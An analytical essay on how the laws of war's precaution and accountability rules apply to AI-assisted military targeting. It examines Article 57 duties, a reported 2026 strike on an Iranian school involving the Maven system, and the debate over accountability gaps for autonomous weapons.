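# Precautions and accountability under the laws of war when AI speeds up targeting

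## What must an attacker do before a strike, and must a person do it?

International humanitarian law, also called the laws of war, is the body of treaties and custom that limits how parties to an armed conflict may use force. Its main rules on attacks in wars between states are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. The Protocol allows attacks on enemy fighters and military sites, even though such attacks will sometimes kill civilians nearby. But it requires the attacker to check the target, limit harm to civilians and cancel the attack if it proves unlawful.

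Armed forces have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this work. A decision support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to people, who then decide. An autonomous weapon system, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Most of the reported use of AI in targeting involves decision support, but diplomats have focused mainly on autonomous weapons, chiefly in Geneva under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The 1977 treaty was written for human staffs, and lawyers now disagree about whether it requires a person to make the judgements it describes.

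### Distinction and proportionality

The rule of distinction confines attacks to combatants and military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Because the test depends on current circumstances, a depot that the army left years ago fails it even if an old database still lists the depot as military.

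Under Article 50(1), an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) sets a similar rule for objects, but only those normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as places of worship, homes and schools. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that they are not helping the enemy's military action. Neither article gives a figure for how much doubt is enough, which makes the rules awkward to apply when software outputs probabilities.

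Proportionality protects civilians near a lawful target. Article 51(5)(b) bans an attack that may be expected to cause civilian death, injury or damage that would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that an attack is judged by what the attacker could foresee, not by the eventual death toll. The treaty gives no formula for weighing lives against military advantage. A paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2020), the humanitarian organisation that promotes these rules, describes this ban as absolute. An attacker who foresees excessive harm cannot justify the attack by arguing that no better option was practicable.

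### The duties in Article 57

Article 57 turns these prohibitions into steps to take before and during an attack. *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) examines the article clause by clause and treats its duties as binding standards of conduct whose breach makes a state responsible.

The article opens with a duty of constant care to spare civilians. This duty applies to all "military operations", including troop movements and manoeuvres, whereas the later duties apply only to attacks. Quéguiner cites this difference in scope to argue that the duty of constant care has legal force of its own.

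Those who plan or decide upon an attack must also do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. An army must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available, look for more information when in doubt, and update what it knows if time passes before the strike. It need not own advanced reconnaissance equipment or guarantee that its conclusion is right, but bombing on mere suspicion breaks the rule. In Quéguiner's test case, Iraq in 2003, US forces reportedly struck buildings without firm knowledge of who was inside. They reportedly acted on evidence that a senior figure was there, including intercepts of satellite phones, which do not show who is carrying the phone.

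The attacker must also choose weapons and tactics ("means and methods") that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. Timing and angle of approach both matter. In 2003, US forces tried to bomb Iraqi cities at night, when people were off the streets. In the 1991 Gulf war, pilots were advised to attack urban bridges lengthwise, in the hope that bombs that missed would fall in the river and not on houses. Whether the duty extends to precision weapons is contested. Most legal writers leave the choice of weapon to the attacker. Quéguiner disagrees in part. He argues that no state has to buy the most precise weapons, but a state that owns them must use them where practically possible.

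Planners must not launch an attack that they expect to break the proportionality rule. Even after approval, the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it enjoys special protection or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Quéguiner applies this duty to everyone down to the aircrew. During NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia, planners who had already struck a convoy several times began to doubt that it was military. They stopped for more than twenty minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, and called off all further attacks after reports of civilian vehicles among the military ones. In the same campaign, a pilot noticed a church beside a radar site after launching the attack and steered the weapon into the woods.

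An attacker must give effective advance warning of any attack that may affect the civilian population, "unless circumstances do not permit". A warning can come too late to act on, or so early that people stop believing it. NATO warned the Yugoslav authorities on 12 April 1999 about the state broadcaster's tower in Belgrade and struck it on 23 April, by which time the threat no longer seemed real. Civilians who stay after a warning keep their legal protection.

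Finally, when several military objectives offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one that can be attacked with the least danger to civilians, such as a remote stretch of transmission line rather than a telephone exchange in town.

How much an attacker must do depends largely on the word "feasible". When Britain signed the Protocol, its delegation took the word to mean whatever was practicable in all the circumstances at the time, including those relevant to the success of military operations. Critics thought the reference to military success would let attackers put military interests first, and on ratification Britain added humanitarian considerations. States later wrote this fuller reading into Article 3(10) of the CCW's amended protocol on mines and booby-traps, which defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible at the time, taking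 humanitarian and military considerations into account. An ICRC casebook still describes the meaning of these obligations as controversial in many cases, and lists the importance and urgency of destroying the target among the factors that may affect feasibility.

A state that took every feasible precaution and still hit the wrong building has not broken Article 57, though a negligent state has. A committee that reviewed the 1999 campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal went further. It reasoned that if precautions work in a very high percentage of cases, a few failures do not show that they are generally inadequate. This reasoning would help anyone who defends a targeting system by its average accuracy. Quéguiner accepts it only on the condition that each incident is still reviewed individually and that the attacker must change its precautions if harm recurs.

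### What binds the United States, Israel and Iran

As of June 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the Protocol. The United States and Iran signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. Customary law binds states that have not joined the treaty to most of the same rules. It arises from what states do in the belief that the law requires it.

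*Precautions in Attack* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2005), part of the ICRC's study of customary law, finds that the duties to take constant care and all feasible precautions against civilian harm are customary law in all armed conflicts, including civil wars. The ICRC considers proportionality customary law in all of them too. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, regards all of Article 57(2) as customary law, including its rules on verification, choice of means, refraining from or cancelling attacks, and warnings, even though he is far less concerned than the ICRC about autonomous weapons. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of a US strike, also treats the definition of a military objective as customary law.

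The position is less clear for the duty to choose between equivalent targets and for the presumption in cases of doubt. A number of military manuals include the duty, and Just Security cites the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual in support of the presumption, at least for schools.

### The targeting cycle

Armed forces carry out these duties through a staff process called the targeting cycle, which has six phases in the US joint version. Just Security places verification in the target development phase, where staff must confirm that a proposed target is lawful and that the data on it are current. It suggests that this phase failed before a US missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. The table places the other duties by comparing what each one requires with the work done in each phase. The duty of constant care applies in all six.

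*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), is the best guide to where AI fits into targeting. It uses a simpler, four-phase cycle that maps fairly easily onto the US one.

| Phase of the US cycle | Duties that mainly arise | Uses of decision support |
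| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Commander's objectives, guidance and intent | Constant care | Mostly an aspiration so far |
| 2. Target development and prioritisation | Verifying the target; choosing the less harmful of equivalent targets | Nominating and ranking targets, for example by comparing a person's habits with those of known suspects |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Choosing means and methods; estimating civilian harm | Suggesting munitions; mapping infrastructure to improve damage estimates |
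| 4. Commander's decision and force assignment | Refraining from a disproportionate attack | Comparing courses of action |
| 5. Mission planning and force execution | Warning; checking again; cancelling or suspending | Tracking targets; indicating which weapons are available |
| 6. Combat assessment | Constant care in later operations | Assessing damage |

In practice the phases overlap, and staff go back and forth between them. When a target appears suddenly, staff may have only minutes for work that normally takes days. Quéguiner reports that in Iraq in 2003, estimates of civilian harm were much worse for such targets than for planned ones.

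An autonomous weapon operates only in the execution phase. It carries out a general decision that people made earlier, such as what type of target to look for, and selects the particular target itself. Decision-support systems can be used in almost any phase, but a person makes the particular decision. Blanchard and Bruun conclude from this that errors in the two kinds of system do harm differently. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks unless something stops it, whereas a mistaken recommendation kills nobody until someone accepts it and acts on it.

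A system can change from decision support to an autonomous weapon during use. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system fires by itself. Blanchard and Bruun also warn that a decision support system effectively becomes an autonomous weapon if its users approve whatever it proposes.

### "Those who plan or decide"

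Article 57(2)(a) places the duties to verify, to choose means and to refrain on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Anna Rosalie Greipl, in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), calls the phrase one of the few evident signs in the laws of war that a human being must be present. However, only people could plan or decide upon an attack when the article was adopted in 1977, so the phrase may assume a person without requiring one.

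Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, argues that the article requires an analysis but does not specify who must perform it. In future a machine might do the analysis as well as a person, or better. The argument is strong to the extent that it serves the purpose of the rules, which is to spare civilians. If a machine verified targets more reliably than a tired officer, a rule that kept the officer in charge would lead to more civilian deaths. Jensen quotes Paul Ney, then general counsel of the US Defense Department, who said in 2019 that there is "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system". Modern practice also supports the argument. In an example Jensen borrows from the scholar Merel Ekelhof, a fighter pilot bombs through cloud, relying on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the weapon's guidance, without having seen the target or done any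 legal analysis of it.

The ICRC reads the same rules as requiring context-specific judgements from the people who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks. Its case is strongest on proportionality. A tester can count how often a machine correctly identifies a tank, but there is no right answer to whether twelve expected civilian deaths are excessive for an attack on a given bridge, and reasonable commanders differ. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, whom Jensen quotes, argues that a system that learns from examples needs precise labels, which deliberately vague rules can hardly supply. Without agreed answers, it is hard to say what it would mean for a machine to apply proportionality "better".

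Jensen partly concedes the point. A state that wants to field an autonomous weapon must be sure that the weapon can apply all these rules, including proportionality, and Jensen accepted in 2020 that technology was not then capable of human-like judgement. Jensen otherwise relies on the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who argues that the usual standard, the reasonable military commander, is a product of history that lawyers could adapt to machines. That is possible, but states would first have to agree on the adapted standard, and they have not.

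The drafting record does not settle whether a person must take these precautions. Switzerland and several other delegations objected to the phrase "those who plan or decide" because it might leave junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors. Most delegations wanted a single provision that also covered close combat, where a junior officer may have to decide. Jensen uses this history to show that responsibility extends up and down the chain of command. It also shows that the delegates were arguing about which people must make these judgments.

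The two camps disagree less than they seem to. By Jensen's own account, a commander always decides to send the weapon and owes the duties in Article 57. The camps differ on how close the human judgement must be to the particular strike. The Israeli Harpy NG, one of Jensen's examples, can circle for up to nine hours in search of enemy radars. Its user assesses distinction and proportionality before launch, and the assessment has to hold for as long as the weapon is searching. It may well hold over open sea, but probably not over a town, where people are moving about. Jensen is right that no treaty text demands human control as such and that states have not agreed on how much the law requires. But the existing duties tightly limit, in practice, where and for how long a commander can rely on a judgement made in advance.

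### Software that only recommends

This dispute matters much less for decision support, because a person makes the decision and Article 57 applies to that person on either reading. Even if Jensen is right, a machine could relieve people of the analysis only by completing all of it. A program that nominates buildings leaves people to choose the bomb and weigh the expected deaths against the military advantage.

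How far the person may rely on the AI's output is an open question, but the law on intelligence offers a starting point. Quéguiner accepts that planners work from second-hand reports and need no personal knowledge of the target, but holds them responsible if they decide wrongly through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. An AI recommendation can be treated much like an intelligence report. The planner may use it, but must know enough about its typical failures to recognise when there is reason for doubt. If attackers must use the most effective means of verification reasonably available, a force that owns software that reliably catches mistakes may also be obliged to use it.

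In a position that Jensen quotes, the ICRC asks that decision-support systems be designed and used so that combatants can make the legal judgements themselves, which requires more than a human signature. The Lieber Institute article shows why a signature alone may offer little protection. A system that looks for threats in the way people walk may flag a disabled civilian whose gait was missing from its training data, and an operator who already suspects that person is unlikely to notice the error. The operator still makes the legal classification, but the software has influenced it.

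Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare before using them, and Jensen relies on these reviews to keep out autonomous weapons that cannot apply the rules. Blanchard and Bruun find it much less clear that Article 36 covers decision-support software. The ICRC argues that it does when the software is part of a weapon platform or influences how forces use their weapons. Until states settle the question, they may start using software that recommends targets without the review on which Jensen's case for autonomy depends.

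## Can the duties be met when targets are produced at machine speed?

The United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The total reached 13,000 after a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). US forces relied on the Maven Smart System, decision-support software from Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources. Senior US officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) said that Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them.

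The duties in Article 57 apply to each attack, so the thousandth target needs as good a check as the first. The article does not limit how many targets an army may attack in a day. Whether AI helps the army check each target well depends largely on how the army uses the time AI saves.

### More checks or more targets

Software can compare a database entry with recent satellite images and public maps in seconds and flag contradictions for an analyst. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that automated comparison with services such as Google Maps could reduce errors, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. If software also does the routine sorting, analysts have more time for doubtful cases.

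Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that forces now use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. Operators then have very little time to review each one. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, said that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that simply copies existing military tasks can repeat such errors faster. People also tend to trust a machine's proposals too much (automation bias), so an analyst who starts from the software's answer may check it less thoroughly than one who starts from the evidence.

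The same software could serve either purpose. Lewis said militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

### Whose haste?

Speed affects which checks are feasible, and therefore how much the duty to verify requires. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, proposes that a precaution is feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, which can include delay, extra staff and real targets that escape. If read carelessly, this test would let an army speed up its operations until careful checks became impracticable, then argue that they were not feasible.

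It makes more sense to ask what harm a delay would have caused. If a missile launcher is about to fire on a city, people may die during a half-hour check, and the enemy has set the deadline. But a naval base that has stood in the same place for decades will probably still be there tomorrow, so the attacker's own timetable is a weak excuse for skipping the check. The attacker could have started later, assigned more analysts or struck fewer targets on the first day.

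The best reply is that speed itself has military value. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said in March that AI tools helped leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". A surprise opening attack may destroy aircraft and missile launchers before they disperse. But this justifies haste only for targets that delay would put out of reach, and a high number of strikes is not a military advantage in itself. According to an Axios report that O'Connor cites, Cooper had told Washington by July that the target list was mostly exhausted. Yet Iran was still attacking US forces in the region in late November.

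### A worked example

These figures are illustrative and do not describe any real army's error rate. A thousand targets in 24 hours is about one every 86 seconds. If each check takes 30 minutes, checking all of them takes 500 analyst-hours, or about 42 analysts each working one 12-hour shift. If 2% of the entries are out of date, the list contains 20 wrong targets. Checks that catch 80% of those leave four.

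| Targets | Out-of-date entries (2%) | Share that checks catch | Wrong targets left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 20 | None | 20 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 40% (hurried checks) | 12 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 80% | 4 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 80% | 20 |

The last row shows that a larger target list can cancel out the benefit of better checks. With five times as many targets, an army that checks carefully leaves as many wrong targets on its list as an army that checks nothing on the shorter one.

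The average of 86 seconds does not measure how long anyone spends on a target, because armed forces prepare many targets long before a war, and an analyst may have studied a given site for days. This makes it harder to argue that there was no time to check, but the work can be years old when the war starts. The checks must also draw on something other than the original entry, because officers who consult the same old database will all confirm the same mistake.

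### Precautions before the last human check

Much of the debate about decision support concerns how long the final reviewer has to decide. Wolf looks at what an army can do before a proposed target reaches the reviewer. The army must decide which groups or objects it may lawfully attack, choose a method and a set of features for recognising them, classify each candidate, and find the right person or building. A mistake at any of these stages can kill civilians, so Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers every stage.

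One basic precaution is to measure how often the system is wrong, because without that figure nobody can say how many lives an improvement would save. If 20% of proposed targets are civilians, halving the errors could justify a long delay that might not be worthwhile if only 1% were. An army may also have to use a slower method if that method leads to fewer mistakes.

The choice of features matters especially when fighters wear no uniform. Software may then combine many weak signs, such as frequent changes of phone or address. In one of Wolf's hypothetical examples, 99% of the people who show every sign are fighters, but only half of all fighters show every sign. A commander who accepts a looser match will find more fighters but also put more civilians on the target list. Deciding how close a match to require is therefore itself a precaution, and it affects every later target.

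The final reviewer can rarely retrace how the software combined these signs. Wolf suggests having reviewers check a further feature that the software has not used. If the army later tracks the person by phone, it must also consider how often someone else has the phone.

These proposals are practical, but the weighing test behind them is Wolf's own interpretation. The treaty definition of feasible precautions includes humanitarian and military considerations but no method for balancing them. Measuring errors also requires an army to find out whom it killed. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards.

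Wolf applies the scheme to Lavender, a system the Israeli army allegedly used in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported that Lavender gave most of Gaza's 2.33 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. People above a threshold became proposed targets. The magazine's sources said the reviewer checked only whether the person was male, and that a second program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted operators when the target reached home. The army replied that its staff verify targets in a wider process, just as they would without AI, and Wolf treats the facts as disputed.

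If the allegation is true, the check could not have caught a male civilian whom the software had mistaken for a fighter. A system that wrongly flagged even 1% of two million civilians would list 20,000 of them. If the army's account is right, Lavender supplied leads that others investigated properly, and its error rate is much weaker evidence about who was attacked.

### Numbers and proportionality

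Software can also estimate how many civilians an attack will harm. Some lawyers fear that commanders will then treat proportionality as a mere calculation. A precise figure produced quickly may look objective enough to replace their own judgement of what is excessive. They may also overlook harm that is harder to count, such as displacement, mental injury or lost livelihoods.

An attacker should first take every feasible precaution, then ask whether the remaining harm is excessive. A system that starts by forecasting civilian deaths encourages staff to ask whether they can justify those deaths before they have tried to avoid them.

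These are good reasons to distrust numerical cut-offs, but commanders still need estimates, because they cannot apply the rule if they have no idea how many people are in a building. Armies could improve the estimates by comparing them with the harm that investigators find after a strike, measuring harm the same way both times. Even then, an estimate's accuracy depends on the information about the building, as a strike on a school in Iran showed.

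### The Minab school strike

The Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, shared a block with a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and its building had once belonged to the base. According to Just Security, a fence went up between the two between 2013 and 2016, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. The school had a painted sports field and had had an online presence for years. Public satellite images showed its civilian use.

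The US Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies target data to Central Command, still labelled the building as part of the base. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, according to the Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises. But the tool had no link to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

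Central Command officers reportedly created the coordinates from the old entry without checking it against current intelligence. US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school during lessons on the morning of 28 February. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded in an assessment updated in October. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) report in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that the dead include 120 schoolchildren and at least 26 staff. Other counts range from just over 150 to 175.

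Before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also drastically reduced an office that Congress had created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, Michigan Public (2026) reported in March. According to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a Bloomberg investigation of 18 September listed staffing cuts among the causes, based on officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. In November, O'Connor added "ignored warnings" to the causes that US officials had given the press. The 2019 note may be one of these warnings, but it never reached commanders, so they could hardly have ignored it.

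The public account still rests mainly on leaks. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports that officials told Bloomberg some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. A preliminary assessment in March found the United States at fault. Cooper later testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. CNN reported that the Pentagon also delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By 26 November, the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation.

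### What part did AI play?

In March, officials mostly blamed people and old data for the Iran school strike. The Washington Post (2026) reported on 11 March that the strike was probably due to an intelligence error. On the same day, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data tools were at fault. It added that Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. A week later, Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans. In June, Stan (2026), *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role Claude had played.

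Bloomberg's September investigation gave AI a larger role. Its sources described a chain of failures that included heavy reliance on AI, outdated intelligence, a wrong classification and compressed timelines (Chennamkulath, *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, 2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery", September). On 23 October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a human had made the final decision.

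Most of these accounts can be true together. The mistake was in the database before the war, Maven may have passed it on, and people approved the strike. It is unclear whether Maven made those people less likely to recheck the target. Human reviewers had already missed the error several times, so a slower staff without AI might have missed it too. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) places Minab in a series that includes US strikes in Afghanistan in 2015 and 2021. But a tool that turns old entries into a ranked target list can make them look recently checked.

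### Changes since the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's September reporting. Maven can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell whether a building is in civilian use. Central Command has also added more public information to its targeting process and tightened its review of planned targets before strikes. But Maven still cannot correct the official databases itself, and some defence officials remain worried about outdated entries.

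These changes address the right failure, but there is little public evidence on whether they work. Before-and-after studies, such as the one Airwars published in November 2026 on Project Maven in Somalia, can help, but on their own they cannot isolate the effect of the software. A change in the rules for strikes, the intensity of the fighting or how well people report casualties could produce the same difference.

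### Did the strike breach Article 57?

The duty to verify binds the United States through customary law. The school was not a military objective on 28 February, regardless of how the database classified it. US doctrine protects an attacker who reasonably and in good faith believed that the target was lawful, so the case depends on whether officers did enough to make their belief reasonable.

On the reported facts, the United States did not do everything feasible to verify the target. The target was a fixed building whose civilian use was visible in public images, and the United States had chosen when to start the war. An analyst with a current image would have had good reason to stop the strike. Just Security finds reliance on such old data hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible. The later changes to Maven are further evidence that better checks were practicable, but they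 don't prove it, because feasibility depends on the circumstances at the time. However, the US Government Accountability Office had reported long-standing deficiencies in the database system in 2020, so the weaknesses were known before 2026.

The Pentagon could answer that no system is perfect and that one wrong target in a thousand is a low error rate, but for that defence to work it would have to show what checks it made on this building. US doctrine includes target vetting, an optional step that tests the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone began vetting this target. If analysts vetted the site and made an understandable mistake, the case for a breach would be weaker.

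Until the Pentagon shows that, the evidence points to a breach of the duty to verify. This holds under every account of AI's role, because people had to check the entry whether they took it from the database or from Maven. The United States may already have breached the duty of constant care by leaving its analysts' notes disconnected from its target database for years. Criminal liability is a separate question with a higher threshold.

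A further breach may have occurred during the strike. Just Security describes three impacts. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents, and the second missile hit that room. The duty to cancel or suspend the attack applied if anyone watching could have recognised the school and diverted the remaining missiles. If nobody could intervene after launch, only the check beforehand could have protected the pupils.

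## Who is responsible when an AI-assisted attack kills civilians unlawfully?

A failure to verify that the school in Minab was a lawful target puts the United States in breach of the laws of war. It is harder to say whether any person committed a crime, because criminal liability depends on what each individual knew or ignored, and many people handled the target before the missiles hit it. Philosophers had discussed a purer version of this problem years earlier, in debates about weapons that choose their own targets.

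### Sparrow's argument

In "Killer Robots", published in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* in 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It has reasons, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face it here. His argument runs as follows:

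1. An army fights justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. When an autonomous weapon does something like this, the candidates are the programmer, the commander and the machine.
3. None of them can fairly answer for it.
4. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

The first premise rests on the respect soldiers owe even their enemies. Killing people in a way that leaves nobody answerable treats their lives as if they hardly mattered.

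Programmers deserve blame if they were careless. But if they warned the army that the system would sometimes attack the wrong target, the army took the risk. A system that learns from experience will also do things that its programmers could not foresee. Sparrow compares blaming programmers for those actions to blaming parents for what their adult children do.

Commanders are normally responsible for the weapons they use, including shells that go astray. Sparrow objects that the more a machine chooses for itself, the less the commander's order determines who dies. He also argues that nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer.

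The argument therefore applies only to a machine that is autonomous enough to be beyond its commander's control but not enough like a person to be held responsible itself. Sparrow uses child soldiers to show that this middle ground exists, since their officers cannot fully control them but they are too young to bear full responsibility.

His critics can also use the comparison, because the law punishes adults who use children in war. In 2012 the International Criminal Court (ICC) convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting and using children in war, a crime that does not depend on what the children went on to do.

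Few existing weapons fall in Sparrow's middle ground. The Harpy NG, for example, attacks enemy radars, and a commander who launches it knows what it will look for. Sparrow accepts that commanders are responsible for weapons this simple.

### The legal version

In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic took up Sparrow's argument. They added the manufacturer to his list of those who might be held responsible and rejected all four candidates. They were more concerned than Sparrow with the practical effects of punishment, which deters later crimes and gives victims some redress. Both are lost if nobody is held responsible for what a weapon does.

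*Mind the Gap* (2015) argues that a commander who uses an autonomous weapon to massacre civilians commits a war crime, so there is no gap in accountability in that case. It finds a gap when the weapon does something that its user neither intended nor foresaw. Command responsibility, which makes commanders criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, would not close this gap, because a machine cannot commit a crime or be punished by a commander.

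The report found civil claims little better, at least in the United States. The government is immune from claims over the military's combat activities. Contractors are largely immune too, if they built the weapon to government-approved specifications and told the government about the dangers they knew of. A victim's family abroad would also have to prove a defect in a very complicated product. A no-fault scheme could compensate them, but according to the report, money alone would not amount to accountability.

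*A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) extends the case to human rights law, which applies to peacetime policing as well as war. It argues that because that law gives victims of an unlawful killing a right to a remedy, a weapon that prevents investigation and punishment causes a further violation.

### Replies to Sparrow

Many critics answer that commanders are responsible for choosing a weapon they cannot predict. An officer who releases one in a city takes a serious risk with other people's lives, and deserves blame even without foreseeing the particular victim. This argument covers reckless deployment, but not an officer who tested the weapon, had good reason to trust it, and then learned that it had killed surrendering soldiers.

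In *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), Marcus Schulzke argues that responsibility for an autonomous weapon's actions should be shared among its developers and the military and civilian leaders who oversee its use. Armies already divide responsibility in this way along the chain of command. However, a criminal court can convict someone only if that person's own share of the responsibility is large enough.

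Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that some wrongful deaths may be nobody's fault. They compare weapons with other engineered products, for which societies accept some rate of failure. If a bridge meets a sound standard and an extraordinary flood destroys it, perhaps nobody is to blame. Regulators could set a tolerable failure rate for weapons too, provided that they distribute the risk fairly. That is hard to do, because civilians in an enemy town bear the risk of a weapon and usually gain nothing from it, whereas people who cross a bridge benefit from it. The scheme is much easier to defend if the weapon endangers those civilians less than human soldiers would.

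The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes in *War Torts* (2016) that states pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons even if no person acted wilfully. This would compensate victims and give states a reason to buy safer weapons, but it would not resolve Sparrow's concern that no person can be blamed.

These replies shrink the gap a good deal. They leave the cases in which someone uses a machine carefully and it still does something terrible. A commander who cannot predict what a weapon will attack can hardly have done everything feasible to verify its targets, so Article 57 already forbids many of the uses that worried Sparrow.

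### Does the gap reach software that only recommends?

Sparrow's argument does not apply directly to Maven or Lavender, because an officer approves the target and can refuse it. Blanchard and Bruun hold that people remain legally responsible whether they use autonomous weapons or systems that recommend targets.

But it is not always fair to blame the person who approved the strike. If a reviewer has seconds for each target, cannot see the underlying evidence and has orders to keep up, blaming the reviewer alone would be as unfair as blaming Sparrow's commander. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they take the blame for a system they barely control. The people who set the pace and decided what the reviewer would see could have chosen differently, so they can fairly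 be held responsible for the result.

The people responsible may be difficult to identify. Blanchard and Bruun describe two obstacles. Nobody may be able to explain why the software produced a given output, and many people shape its behaviour between design and use. In the Minab case, according to Just Security, Central Command's targeting officers, its lawyers and the approving commander shared the duty to verify. A lawyer who reviewed the old data would not have found the error in it. With decision support, then, the greater danger is that many people are partly responsible but none of them did enough wrong for a criminal conviction.

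### Intent, recklessness and negligence

Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, requires intent and knowledge unless the Statute provides otherwise. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. The court's judges have interpreted the second test as requiring virtual certainty. The crime closest to the Minab strike is intentionally directing attacks against civilian objects, under Article 8(2)(b)(ii).

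The Yugoslavia tribunal applied a lower standard of intent in 2003, when it convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the sniping and shelling of civilians in Sarajevo. The judges held that "wilful" attacks on civilians include reckless ones, in which the attacker is not certain of the result but accepts that it may happen, but not merely negligent ones.

The table applies these standards, and the US military offence of dereliction of duty, to an officer who approves a strike on a school.

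| The officer's state of mind | Rome Statute, Article 30 | Yugoslavia tribunal | US dereliction of duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows that the building is a school | Sufficient | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Sees a real risk that it is a school and does not check (recklessness) | Probably insufficient | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Should have seen the risk but did not (negligence) | Insufficient | Insufficient | Sufficient |

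Lawyers disagree most about recklessness, partly because of their training. Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016) explains that lawyers from civil-law countries, such as those of continental Europe, are more likely to count recklessness as a form of intent. *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes* (2021) questions whether tribunal judgments can carry so much weight, since states have the main responsibility for trying war crimes. *“Mistakes” in War* (2024) includes liability for recklessness among its proposed reforms to both US law and the laws of war, which suggests that neither clearly provides for it now.

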